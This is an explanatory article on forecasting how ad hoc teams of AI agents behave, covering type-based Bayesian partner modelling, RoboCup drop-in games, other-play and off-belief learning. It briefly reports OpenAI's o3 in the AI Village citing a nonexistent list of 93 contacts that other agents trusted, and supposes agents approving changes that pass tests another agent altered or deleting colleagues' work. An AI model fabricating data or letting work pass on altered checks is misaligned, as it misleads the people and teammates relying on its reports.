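# Predicting the behaviour of AI agent teams assembled on the fly

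## What an unplanned agent team is and what it means to predict one

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result. In most current agents, a language model chooses the actions. Agents that have to work together without having trained together or agreed on a plan beforehand form what researchers call an ad hoc team. Predicting how such a team will behave is a different problem from predicting how one agent will. It became a practical problem in 2025, when agents from different makers began to interact in shared code, in markets and on people's phones.

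A company might have two agents, GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, working in its GitHub repository, which stores the project's shared files. Both agents open pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they enter the main code. An engineer then adds a third agent, Anthropic's Claude. Each maker has tested its own agent at length, but nobody has tested the three together. Claude might tidy a file that Codex is halfway through rewriting. Copilot might approve Claude's change because it passes tests that Codex has just altered. The engineer would like to know in advance how the three agents will work together.

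GitHub has offered this arrangement since February 2026. Its *Pick your agent* describes how a customer can assign Copilot, Claude and Codex to the same task, or have one agent look for faults in another's work. The three agents run on one platform with shared context and memory, according to GitHub's *Claude and Codex now available for Copilot Business Pro users* (2026).

### The terms

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, define it as a probability distribution over actions, given the agent's whole history of observations and actions. A policy can therefore be partly random, so the same history can lead to different actions. The history includes what the teammates have done, so an agent with an unchanged policy may act quite differently with a new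 partner. For an agent that runs on a language model, the policy depends on the model together with its instructions, tools and stored notes. A customer who edits the instructions changes the policy, even if the model stays the same.

Peter Stone and colleagues posed ad hoc teamwork as a formal challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) names three assumptions that distinguish it from related problems. The members have had no chance to coordinate before the task begins. No member controls the others; it can influence them only in ways their policies already allow. All members share an objective, although each may have further aims that do not conflict with it. The repository fits all three assumptions reasonably well. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent fit the third less well, since both want a deal but they want opposite prices.

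Joint behaviour is everything the team does as a whole, including harm. If the three agents repair a bug but delete a colleague's unfinished work in the process, both are part of their joint behaviour. A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only because every member makes it, like driving on the left. When two pull requests clash, the team could handle the older one first or the smaller one first, and either rule works as long as all members follow the same one. The partner distribution is the range of partners an agent may meet and how often it meets each. Developers seldom know it. Villin and colleagues point out that a common practice is to train against every partner in a collection equally often, which gives the best result for that mix but no assurance about other mixes.

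### Where such teams form

Code repositories provide the best counts. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, including 45,269 that one product wrote and a different product reviewed. These were only 1.6% of the total, but their number rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. Their median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes, which leaves little time for a person to look first.

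In commerce, agents increasingly meet through a common protocol, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. An agent publishes a card listing what it can do and how to reach it, and agents from other makers read the card and send that agent tasks with no person in between. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal on shopping agents that deal with merchants' agents over products, prices and orders.

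Phones are a third setting. Huawei uses A2A to connect its assistant, Celia, to the agents inside other companies' apps, and the Agentic AI Foundation names Tencent's WeChat among the first large apps to connect. Such a protocol sets how agents exchange messages and tasks but doesn't change their policies.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest, runs a mixed team of agents in public view. *How the AI Village works*, by Binksmith, describes the set-up. Every weekday since 1 April 2025, agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories have pursued a goal that the staff post in a group chat, such as organising a park cleanup or selling merchandise. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a shared GitHub organisation. After about every 40 actions, it chooses what to record in notes and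 starts a new session with them. In a typical week the staff send one message to start the goal and one to four to steer it. The Village began with four agents and grew past 15. Kozobarich, an outside observer, later counted 27 agents running eight hours a day in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

The staff add a new model whenever a leading developer releases one. The Village is then closest to an ad hoc team in the strict sense, because the newcomer has not practised with any of the others, while the older members have been together for months.

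Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers the project's first nine months, during which 19 models worked on 16 goals. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Every other agent believed the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. Testing o3 alone could have revealed its habit of inventing data, but not how readily the other agents would believe it. Sharing information sometimes helped the agents. In a contest to play the most games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others who copied their choices scored more than they would have alone. When the staff reran the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had picked.

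As Tekofsky notes, these episodes show what can happen but not how often. The Village runs one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and another run of the same week might go differently. In a few trials, a single agent working alone on a Village goal was usually about as effective as the whole group. By the end of 2025, newer models made things up less and stayed on task longer. Kozobarich expects further progress to fix many of the errors single agents make but not, by itself, the errors that arise between agents. This judgement rests on observation, and the Village has no control group to test it.

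### Four things a forecast can state

A forecast that the engineer can check against what happens would state at least one of four quantities: the average result, the spread of results, the chance of a given failure, or the worst case. A forecast that "the three agents will work well together" is too vague to check.

The average result is the team's mean score over many runs, or the share of tasks it completes. Most agent benchmarks report little else.

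The spread is how far single runs stray from the average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why it needs its own measure. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the other half has the same average success rate as an agent with a 50% chance of completing each task. To distinguish the two agents, the researchers run each task several times, take the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at that task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They used this and eleven other measures to examine 15 models, each working as a single agent, and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

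The chance of a given failure is the probability of one named event, such as the team wiping a customer database. Such events can be serious but so rare that they barely change an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic.

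The worst case is the lowest result possible under stated conditions, and much depends on the conditions. Villin and colleagues write U(π, σ) for the expected score of a policy π in a scenario σ, where the scenario fixes who the teammates are. If β(σ) is the probability of meeting that scenario, the average result is

U(π, β) = Σ β(σ) · U(π, σ), summed over all scenarios σ,

and the worst case is the smallest U(π, σ) among them. An average cannot fall below its smallest term. The worst case is therefore a floor that holds for every partner distribution, as long as the scenarios that occur are on the list. It is a floor under expected scores, however, so a scenario with a comfortable U can still contain a disastrous run. Villin and colleagues also use a companion measure, regret, which is the gap between the policy's score in a scenario and the best score that any policy could get there. With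 it a tester can tell an agent that coordinates badly from one whose teammates nobody could have helped.

### A table of pairings

An invented example shows how these quantities can differ. Agents A, B and C come from three makers. Every possible pair, including pairs made of two copies of the same agent, does the same repair job 100 times, and each run gets a score from 0 to 100. Each cell gives a pair's average score, with its lowest and highest scores in brackets. A score of 0 means the pair deleted working code.

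| | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 (85–95) | 70 (66–74) | 70 (0–95) |
| **B** | 70 (66–74) | 90 (86–94) | 40 (35–45) |
| **C** | 70 (0–95) | 40 (35–45) | 90 (84–96) |

A with B and A with C have the same average, so the two pairs are equally predictable for someone who needs only a long-run figure. For a manager who has to plan around tomorrow's run, A with B is easier to predict, because it will score within a few points of 70, while A with C might score almost anything. If three of the 100 runs of A with C ended at 0, the estimated chance of deletion would be 3%, which may matter more to the owner of the code than any other number in the table. B with C is nearly as easy to forecast as A with B, but it does the job much worse.

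The table shows the worst case for A with C, because that pair scored 0 and no run can score lower. For every other pair, it gives only the lowest score in 100 runs, and the worst case may be lower. A and B never scored below 66, but if they delete working code once in every thousand runs, there is about a nine in ten chance that it would not happen in a batch of 100.

The diagonal cells show self-play, in which an agent works with copies of itself. The other cells show cross-play, in which it works with partners from other makers or from separate training runs. Each of the three makers can measure its own self-play score without anyone else's help and would see a reassuring 90, but the cross-play scores average 60. Copies have an advantage because they tend to share conventions. For example, if A always lets the older pull request go first, so does its copy.

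The partner distribution determines how much each cross-play cell counts. If B meets A nine times in ten and C once, its average across partners is 67. If B meets C nine times in ten and A once, its average is 43, although no agent has changed.

Real tables of this kind are patchy. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) tried to merge pairs of agents' pull requests that were open in the same repository at the same time. Pairs from the same agent product conflicted in 19.8% of cases, and pairs from different products in 41.7%. This looks like a gap between the diagonal and the rest of the table, but nobody assigned the agents to repositories at random, and projects that use several makers' agents may differ in other ways. Mixed pairs appeared in only 122 of 2,807 repositories, in data that end in July 2025, and Xu and colleagues could test just 115 of them.

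Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did assign models at random, though all of them came from a single maker. In December 2025, agents for 69 employees traded their owners' belongings without a human approving any deal. In two of the four runs, each person's agent was randomly assigned either the larger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers averaged $18.63 per deal with Opus buyers and $24.18 with Haiku buyers. Differences in the goods may explain part of that gap, but Opus buyers still paid $2.45 less on average for the same item. A forecast of what an Opus seller will earn therefore needs to account for the buyer's model.

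The company in the opening case has three agents in its repository, and a table of pairs does not cover all three working together. Larger teams need larger tables, which soon become too big for anyone to fill, so forecasts for untested teams need another basis. Researchers disagree about what it should be. Some would model the members, estimating each agent's policy from its record or its first few moves and then predicting how the policies will combine. Others would train agents to work with strangers, using partners so varied that a new one makes little difference to the result. A third group would test the whole team, because some behaviour appears only when the members interact. Still others expect many failures to be unpredictable, and would use permissions, spending caps and human approval to limit what any team can do, so that an unforeseen failure stays small.

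## The view that teams can be forecast from models of their members

An engineer who cannot test every possible team may still know the individual agents well enough to forecast how they will behave together. For example, an engineer who knows the habits of Codex and Claude could foresee their clash over a half-rewritten file without running the two together. Research on ad hoc teamwork has developed this idea for two decades, mostly from the position of an agent that has just joined a team. The newcomer watches its teammates, infers their policies, predicts their next actions and chooses its own to suit. Someone outside the team could use the same inference to forecast what the team will do.

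Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied a newcomer to a robot soccer team whose other players had their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. They proposed two techniques, one adaptive and one predictive. As MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014) explain in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, the newcomer had a playbook, or list of team plans, that differed from its teammates'. Over hundreds of games, it learned which plays succeeded, and predicted which roles its teammates would take.

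### The 2010 challenge and its test

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues compared the problem to helping after a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help, but they share no language and none knows which of the others has a phone or can give first aid. Someone with first-aid training should examine the rider, unless another helper turns out to be a doctor. Stone and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that could fit in this quickly. It would have to work with its teammates as they were, because other people had programmed them and might no longer be able to change them.

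They also set out a test for comparing two candidate agents. The tester needs a range of tasks, a pool of possible teammates and a way to score a team's work. The test has six steps:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Pick a team of two or more agents at random from the pool, leaving out any team whose expected score falls below a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task and add the team's score to the first candidate's total.
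5. Put the second candidate in the same place, with the same task and teammates, and add that score to the second candidate's total.
6. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for this pool and these tasks.

In the company's repository, the task might be a bug report and the team might be Copilot, Codex and an older in-house agent. The tester would replace the in-house agent first with Claude and then with a rival. Both candidates face the same tasks and teammates, so any difference between their totals comes from the candidates or from chance. But the totals measure only average results, and the minimum in step 2 excludes hopeless teams, even though a company may well encounter them in practice.

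The candidates know the pool of possible teammates in advance but not which ones they will get in a given round. Stone and colleagues therefore suggested giving an agent a way of working with each class of teammate and a method for recognising which class it has met.

### Inferring a teammate's type

Most later work calls these classes types. A type is one hypothesis about the policy a teammate follows. An expert can write the types by hand, or researchers can learn them from recorded behaviour or train a varied population of agents, according to Mirsky and colleagues. The newcomer gives each type on its list a starting probability, called a prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches:

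belief in type k ∝ prior for k × probability that k gave to the actions seen

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The newcomer calculates this product for every type, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the list holds two types with equal priors. At each move, type A goes left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.3. If the teammate goes left twice, the probability of those moves is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under type A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under type B. The newcomer's belief in A is then 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9. To forecast the third move, the newcomer weights each type's prediction by its belief in that type, so the probability of another left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

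Two moves were enough for a fairly confident forecast. The newcomer can then simulate many possible futures, each time drawing the teammate's type from its beliefs, and choose the action with the best average result.

The method also avoids the need for a table of pairings, which grows too large to fill. Four types and three teammates give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible line-ups, but the newcomer needs only four models to simulate them all. Mirsky and colleagues recommend planning with types when a team's composition is likely to be new, because the planner can reason about each member separately.

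### The pursuit game

*Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) reports the first experiments on the challenge. Four predators chased one randomly moving prey on a grid whose edges wrapped around, and could catch it only by blocking all four sides. The predators could see one another but could not communicate. The researchers controlled one predator, the newcomer, which kept no memory from one chase to the next.

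They wrote four types for the other three predators. A greedy predator, for example, heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey. A teammate-aware one may give up its cell to a teammate that is farther away, and it assumes the others will make way for it too. The table gives the average number of steps to capture the prey over 1,000 chases on a 20 × 20 grid, so lower is better.

| Teammates | Newcomer plans from its list of types | Newcomer copies a fixed behaviour |
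|---|---|---|
| All of one listed type, which the newcomer must infer | 27.83 | 173.46 (the teammates' own) |
| Any mix of the four listed types | 20.19 | 96.32 (a listed type picked at random) |
| Programs by students, none of them listed | 26.47 | 37.83 (the student's own) |

The figures in the first row are for a type that picks its destinations partly at random. A newcomer that knew this type from the start needed 26.14 steps, so having to infer it added fewer than two steps. The students' programs came from a class assignment, and the researchers kept the 12 of 41 that caught the prey within 15 steps on average on a 5 × 5 grid. None of the models on the newcomer's list was correct for these teammates, but the newcomer still did better than the student's own fourth predator.

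A wrong model can slow a newcomer down, however. On the 5 × 5 grid, a newcomer that planned for greedy teammates took 9.92 steps when they were actually teammate-aware, against 5.66 with the right model. The difference was small when the teammates acted partly at random, perhaps because a plan for such teammates already has to allow for unexpected moves.

Barrett and colleagues also let the newcomer build an extra model of the students' predators during the chase. This cut the average chase on the 5 × 5 grid from 10.26 steps to 7.98. By the end of a typical chase, the new model had only 27 observed moves to learn from. Its predictions were right 26% of the time, yet the newcomer gave it two-thirds of the weight. The researchers think the model helped because the newcomer considered a wider range of actions and so got stuck less often. A newcomer can therefore improve a team's results without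 forecasting its teammates well. An engineer who needs the forecast itself needs to know how accurate the predictions are, as well as the team's score.

### Robot soccer with strangers

In 2013, the organisers of RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, tried something closer to real life than the pursuit game, which had one newcomer and simple rules. They held pick-up soccer games between teams of robots from different laboratories, in one league with physical robots and two in simulation. MacAlpine and colleagues helped to organise the games and entered their own players, UT Austin Villa. Their physical robots used teammates' reported positions to estimate which of them would go for the ball. Their players in the 3D simulation could also check whether a teammate's messages were accurate and ignore an unreliable teammate, but no other entrant used the shared message format, so they had no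 messages to check.

The official results were a poor guide to the players' quality. In the 2D simulation, nine entrants played seven games in total. MacAlpine and colleagues later replayed the challenge over 4,200 games covering every combination of entrants, and the team that had come last came third. Teams that were good at ordinary soccer tended to do better with unfamiliar teammates, but WrightEagle, which had ranked first among the entrants in ordinary soccer, came last in the replay.

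The most effective change that MacAlpine and colleagues tested in the 3D simulation was simply to make UT Austin Villa's player dribble and never kick. This raised its average goal difference from 0.78 to 1.37 per game. The researchers think the change helped because their player was more skilful than most of its teammates, so a pass usually sent the ball to someone weaker. A rough estimate of the teammates' skill would have been enough to justify the change, without any detailed prediction of their moves.

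The physical league went on to run larger competitions. Genter, Laue and Stone (2017) report in *Three Years of the RoboCup Standard Platform League Drop-In Player Competition* that it held 38 games over three years, with 56 entries from 30 organisations. They still list judging which teammates to trust, and which are willing to coordinate, among the open problems.

The competitions also led to a direct attempt to forecast untested teams. In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) modelled the goal difference in a game as the sum of a strength for each player, a bonus or penalty for each pair of teammates, and another for each pair of opponents. With ten types of player, the model has 10 + 45 + 45 = 100 numbers to estimate. The players could form 126 match-ups. MacAlpine and Stone fitted the model to games from half of these, predicted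 the other half, and estimated each player's average result from the played and predicted games together. Measured against the averages from all 1,260 games, these estimates had half the mean squared error of estimates from the played games alone, and less than a third in a second set of players.

This is encouraging for forecasting new line-ups, but the conditions were favourable. The players were variants of one program that differed in walking speed and in whether they got in their teammates' way. The benchmark averages included the games used to fit the model. Every pair had already played together, so the model could not have covered a player that had never played with any of the others.

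MacAlpine and Stone then predicted how each of the real 2015 entrants would do in mixed teams if only skill mattered, using matches in which every team consisted of copies of a single player. They predicted an average advantage of 0.52 goals for an entrant called FUT-K, but its actual advantage in mixed teams was close to zero. Most of the entrants with low teamwork scores interfered with their teammates when going for the ball. Copies of the same program may have learned to avoid this among themselves.

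### A general theory and its guarantee

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) generalises type-based reasoning. Each player in the model has a hidden type that determines its payoffs and how it acts given everything that has happened so far. A type can be any program, including one that learns or one that forms beliefs about the newcomer. Players can have different payoffs, so the model covers a buyer's agent and a seller's agent as well as a team with a single goal.

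The newcomer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and gives each available action a a value:

value(a) = Σ belief(θ) × expected [payoff now + γ × best value later], summed over the possible types θ of the other players

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later payoffs. The newcomer takes the action with the highest value.

The theory's guarantee rests on a 1993 theorem by the economists Kalai and Lehrer. If the true types are on the list and do not change, the newcomer's predictions of how the others will play eventually become correct. If the teammates also learn in a predictable way, or not at all, the newcomer will then act as well as possible. But the guarantee has no time limit, so a team formed for one repair job may finish before the predictions are accurate enough to help.

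Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method without meeting these conditions. A newcomer and two teammates collected food on a simulated grid, where some items were too heavy for one player to lift. The teammates had a limited field of view or learned as they went, and some changed type at random. The newcomer's list held only four simple types, all with unlimited sight, so it included none of the true types. The newcomer still finished 83% of its games, compared with 73–75% for three other learning methods, and its better version earned more than three times as much per step as they did. People who played the same games finished all of them.

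### Several newcomers and changing teams

The classic test replaces one member of a team while the other members stay the same. In a shared repository, several agents may be new at once, and others may come and go. Mirsky and colleagues use the term "open environment" for a setting where the number of teammates changes, and one of the methods they survey, GPL, is suited to it. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) mentions a further extension from 2024, N-agent ad hoc teamwork, for teams whose membership varies.

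In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) place up to three ad hoc agents in a simulated home with a simulated human. The agents do not communicate. Each one predicts the others' next few actions and plans its own chores around those predictions. It makes them with small decision trees, first trained on 1,000 recorded examples of behaviour.

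Forecasting is harder in principle when a team has several newcomers, because each may be modelling the others while they model it. Stone and colleagues pointed out this regress in 2010, and impossibility results show limits on what anyone can learn about partners that adapt.

### Language models that identify their partners

Two recent systems combine type-based reasoning with language models. Both play Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen and must avoid blocking each other or doing the same job twice.

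Wallace and colleagues built ReCollab, which classifies its partner as one of five types, such as one that concentrates on plates or one that concentrates on serving. It records the partner's behaviour for the first 20 of 400 steps and summarises it in a short description, including how long the partner stood beside the plates. GPT-5 receives this description, along with typical figures for each type and five similar examples from a database, and names a type. The agent then switches to a policy that the researchers had trained for that type. For each of three kitchens, the table shows how often each method named the right type and the score the pair then earned.

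| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCollab | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| PLASTIC, an older Bayesian method | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Agent that knows the type from the start | –, 188 | –, 272 | –, 188 |

ReCollab recognised more partners than PLASTIC in every kitchen but scored lower in the second. Scores varied considerably between the five runs, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, did about as well as ReCollab with the same figures on the partner's behaviour, which suggests much of the useful information was already in those figures. Without the database examples, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 66%, 39% and 35%. All the test partners were of types on the list, and only tests with held-out partners could show how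 well ReCollab works with other types.

A partner may also change jobs halfway through. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, therefore estimate what the partner is currently doing, such as chopping or washing up. Their agent cannot inspect the partner's policy, so it assumes that the partner does each job roughly as the agent would. After each of the partner's moves, the agent checks how probable the move was under its current estimate, then updates the estimate. If the move was very improbable and the estimate had been stable and confident, the agent stops what it is doing and asks a language model for a new plan.

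Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that does not revise its beliefs in this way. In the most open kitchen, the two identified the partner's job about equally often (79% and 78% of the time), but ProAgent made poorer use of correct estimates. Even when its estimate was right, it chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of its decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent.

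The new agent outscored ProAgent in eight of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. However, agents trained for the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, scored higher than the new agent in seven of the nine. In the kitchen where neither cook can manage without the other, the language-model agents scored close to zero.

### A teammate that matches no type

The main objection to type-based forecasting is that the true teammate may not be one of the listed types. Suppose the teammate in the earlier example is neither A nor B but repeats left, left, right. After two lefts, the newcomer's belief in A is 0.9 and it expects another left with probability 0.84, but the teammate goes right. The belief in A drops to 0.56. It then recovers, because A gives each cycle of moves a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, while B gives it only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. After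 20 cycles, the belief in A is above 99%, and the newcomer forecasts left with a probability of about 0.9 at every move, even though the teammate goes right at every third move.

More evidence has made the newcomer more confident but no more accurate. Bayes' rule compares the listed types only with one another, so a type that fits the evidence badly can still get the highest probability if the others fit even worse.

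In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's food-gathering games, the newcomer often became confident that a teammate followed a fixed rule, such as going to the nearest food, when the teammate was a learning program. This did little harm, because the learners had come to behave much like the fixed rules. But a learner may later change its behaviour, and a forecast based on the fixed rule would not account for that. In the pursuit game, a student's predator sometimes made a move that no type on the newcomer's list could have made, and the newcomer kept its previous beliefs anyway.

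Supporters of the approach can reasonably reply that the newcomer can test whether any type fits. In 60 moves, type A would go right about 6 times and type B about 42 times, but the teammate went right 20 times. If A were the true type, a count that high would occur less than once in a million trials, and B fits no better, so the newcomer can reject both. Goel and colleagues' check for improbable moves uses the same principle, but it tests only the current best estimate and then chooses again from the same fixed list of jobs.

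If none of the listed types fits a teammate, the newcomer can learn a new one. Barrett and colleagues' extra model did this within a single chase. Dodampegama and Sridharan's agents revise their decision trees when the predictions keep failing. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add "conceptual types", which predict that a teammate will repeat what it did in similar situations. Of four definitions of similarity they tried, one gave good results and the others were less efficient. They also changed the belief formula to give recent actions more weight and to allow a type that once seemed impossible to be considered again. With a teammate that switched between listed types every 10 to 20 steps, an agent using the changed formula did as well as one that always knew the current type.

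These repairs work best for habits that show up often. If a teammate goes right one time in ten, as type A does, but always at the worst moment, counting its left and right moves would not distinguish it from type A. A newcomer that has watched only a few dozen actions is unlikely to have seen a rare failure, such as deleting working code. The teammate's owner may also edit its instructions the next day, and the newcomer would then have to start learning again.

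## The view that agents can be trained to coordinate with strangers

An engineer would have less need to model a new teammate if its maker had trained it to act in ways that strangers can anticipate. This is the aim of research on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner without practising together first. Agents that train only in self-play tend to settle on arbitrary conventions, which fail with partners that settled on different ones. If every maker trained its agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, agents that had never met should make compatible choices, so their training would make the team predictable.

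### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the idea with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they get a reward of 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. The players' developers may have numbered the levers differently, so a rule such as "choose lever 3" doesn't help them coordinate. The players share only the knowledge of each lever's reward.

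In self-play, an agent and its copy settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1.0 every time. Two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever only about one time in nine, so their expected score is 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11.

If both agents treat the nine levers as interchangeable, neither has a reason to prefer one of them, and picking one at random would again give 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one of its kind, so both can choose it and always get 0.9. This is a tenth less than the best possible score, but it doesn't depend on luck. Someone forecasting the result needs to know only that both agents follow this principle.

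### Other-play

Hu and colleagues turned the principle into a training method called other-play. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-play searches for

π* = arg max over π of E [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

The symbols mean the following:

- π is a pair of policies, π¹ for the first player and π² for the second.
- J is the expected score when those two policies play together.
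- Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing that matters. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers.
- φ is one of those relabellings, each being equally likely, and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the relabelling.
- E is the average over all the relabellings, and "arg max" selects the pair π* for which this average is highest.

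If both policies choose lever 3, a random relabelling moves the second player to any of the nine levers with equal chance, so the average payoff is 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, relabelling moves neither player, because no other lever pays 0.9. The average payoff is then 0.9, so other-play selects this pair. In practice, the developer gives each player its own random relabelling in every training game.

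Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and have a limited supply of hints about colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Adding other-play to a standard training method raised the average score of separately trained pairs from 2.5 to 15.3.

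Some conventions survived the shuffling of colours during training. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are shuffled. The method also needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a wider set in Hanabi, including equivalences that are not simple relabellings. To use the method, the developer of a coding agent would have to work out which of the agent's many possible choices in a repository are interchangeable.

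### The formal problem and a gap in other-play

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave the problem an exact form, which they call the label-free coordination game:

1. Each developer receives a copy of the same cooperative task, with its labels shuffled at random.
2. Each developer runs a learning algorithm on that copy and obtains policies for a whole team.
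3. Each developer contributes one member of that team. These members play the original task together, with their policies translated back into its labels.

The developers' shared payoff is the average score over all shufflings. The problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest payoff when every developer uses it.

Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was the best choice. Treutlein and colleagues found a counterexample in a lever game with two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores -1, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. In the first round the players can only choose at random. If they match, there are two ways to match again in the second round. Both can repeat their choice, or both can switch. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

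Either policy earns 0.5 on average when both players follow it, and no policy does better under the other-play objective. If one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a second-round mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5. Some runs of other-play produced one policy and some produced the other. Two developers could therefore apply the same principle correctly and still release agents that coordinate badly with each other.

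Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method with a tie-break, in which each developer trains several candidates and keeps the one that ranks highest on a scoring function all the developers share. They proved that this solves the label-free problem, but they consider it unsatisfactory because an arbitrary shared ranking is just another convention. They propose instead that developers share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds. This version of the problem is closer to the situation of competing companies, but it still lacks a formal statement because nobody has a precise test for what counts as a high-level idea.

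### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes conventions that depend on labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) also restricts what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions. Suppose a partner in Hanabi hints that a card is green. The card is green whatever the partner's reason for the hint. An agent might also infer that the card is safe to play, since the partner chose to mention it. That inference is correct only if the partner follows a convention of hinting at playable cards, so off-belief learning removes the inference.

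The agent learns its new policy, π₁, by assuming that all past actions came from a fixed policy, π₀, and that all future actions will come from π₁. If π₀ acts at random, the agent can infer nothing about what a partner knows from the partner's past choices. It still expects the partner to act competently from now on, so revealing facts to the partner remains worthwhile.

A game with a cat and a dog shows the effect. Alice sees which animal is present, and Bob has to guess. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. In self-play, pairs learn to signal with the light, but in some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog. Agents from different runs therefore score either 10 or −10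 when paired. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess would be worth 0 on average and he would take the 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, the pair is sure to score 10 − 5 = 5, so she does this in every run.

Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, once the developers fix how much randomness the policy contains. Developers who agree on both would arrive at the same policy independently. They can also repeat the process, using π₁ as the new assumption about the past. At this second level, an agent that sees its partner pass up an apparently good move can infer that the partner knows something against it. In Hanabi, the first level scored 20.9 with no conventions and the fourth scored 24.1, with almost no loss when agents from separate training runs were paired. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying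 Conventions*, found that people did no better than the second level on the conventions they share with these agents.

The proof holds for games in which players take turns. When players act simultaneously and only once, as in the lever game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Developers can treat simultaneous moves as sequential, but the order they choose may change the policy, so they would have to agree on one. Coding agents in a shared repository often work at the same time. Separate training runs can also produce different policies in practice. In the cat-and-dog game, this happened at the higher levels because training errors in rare situations grew from one level to the next.

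### A shared principle in plain language

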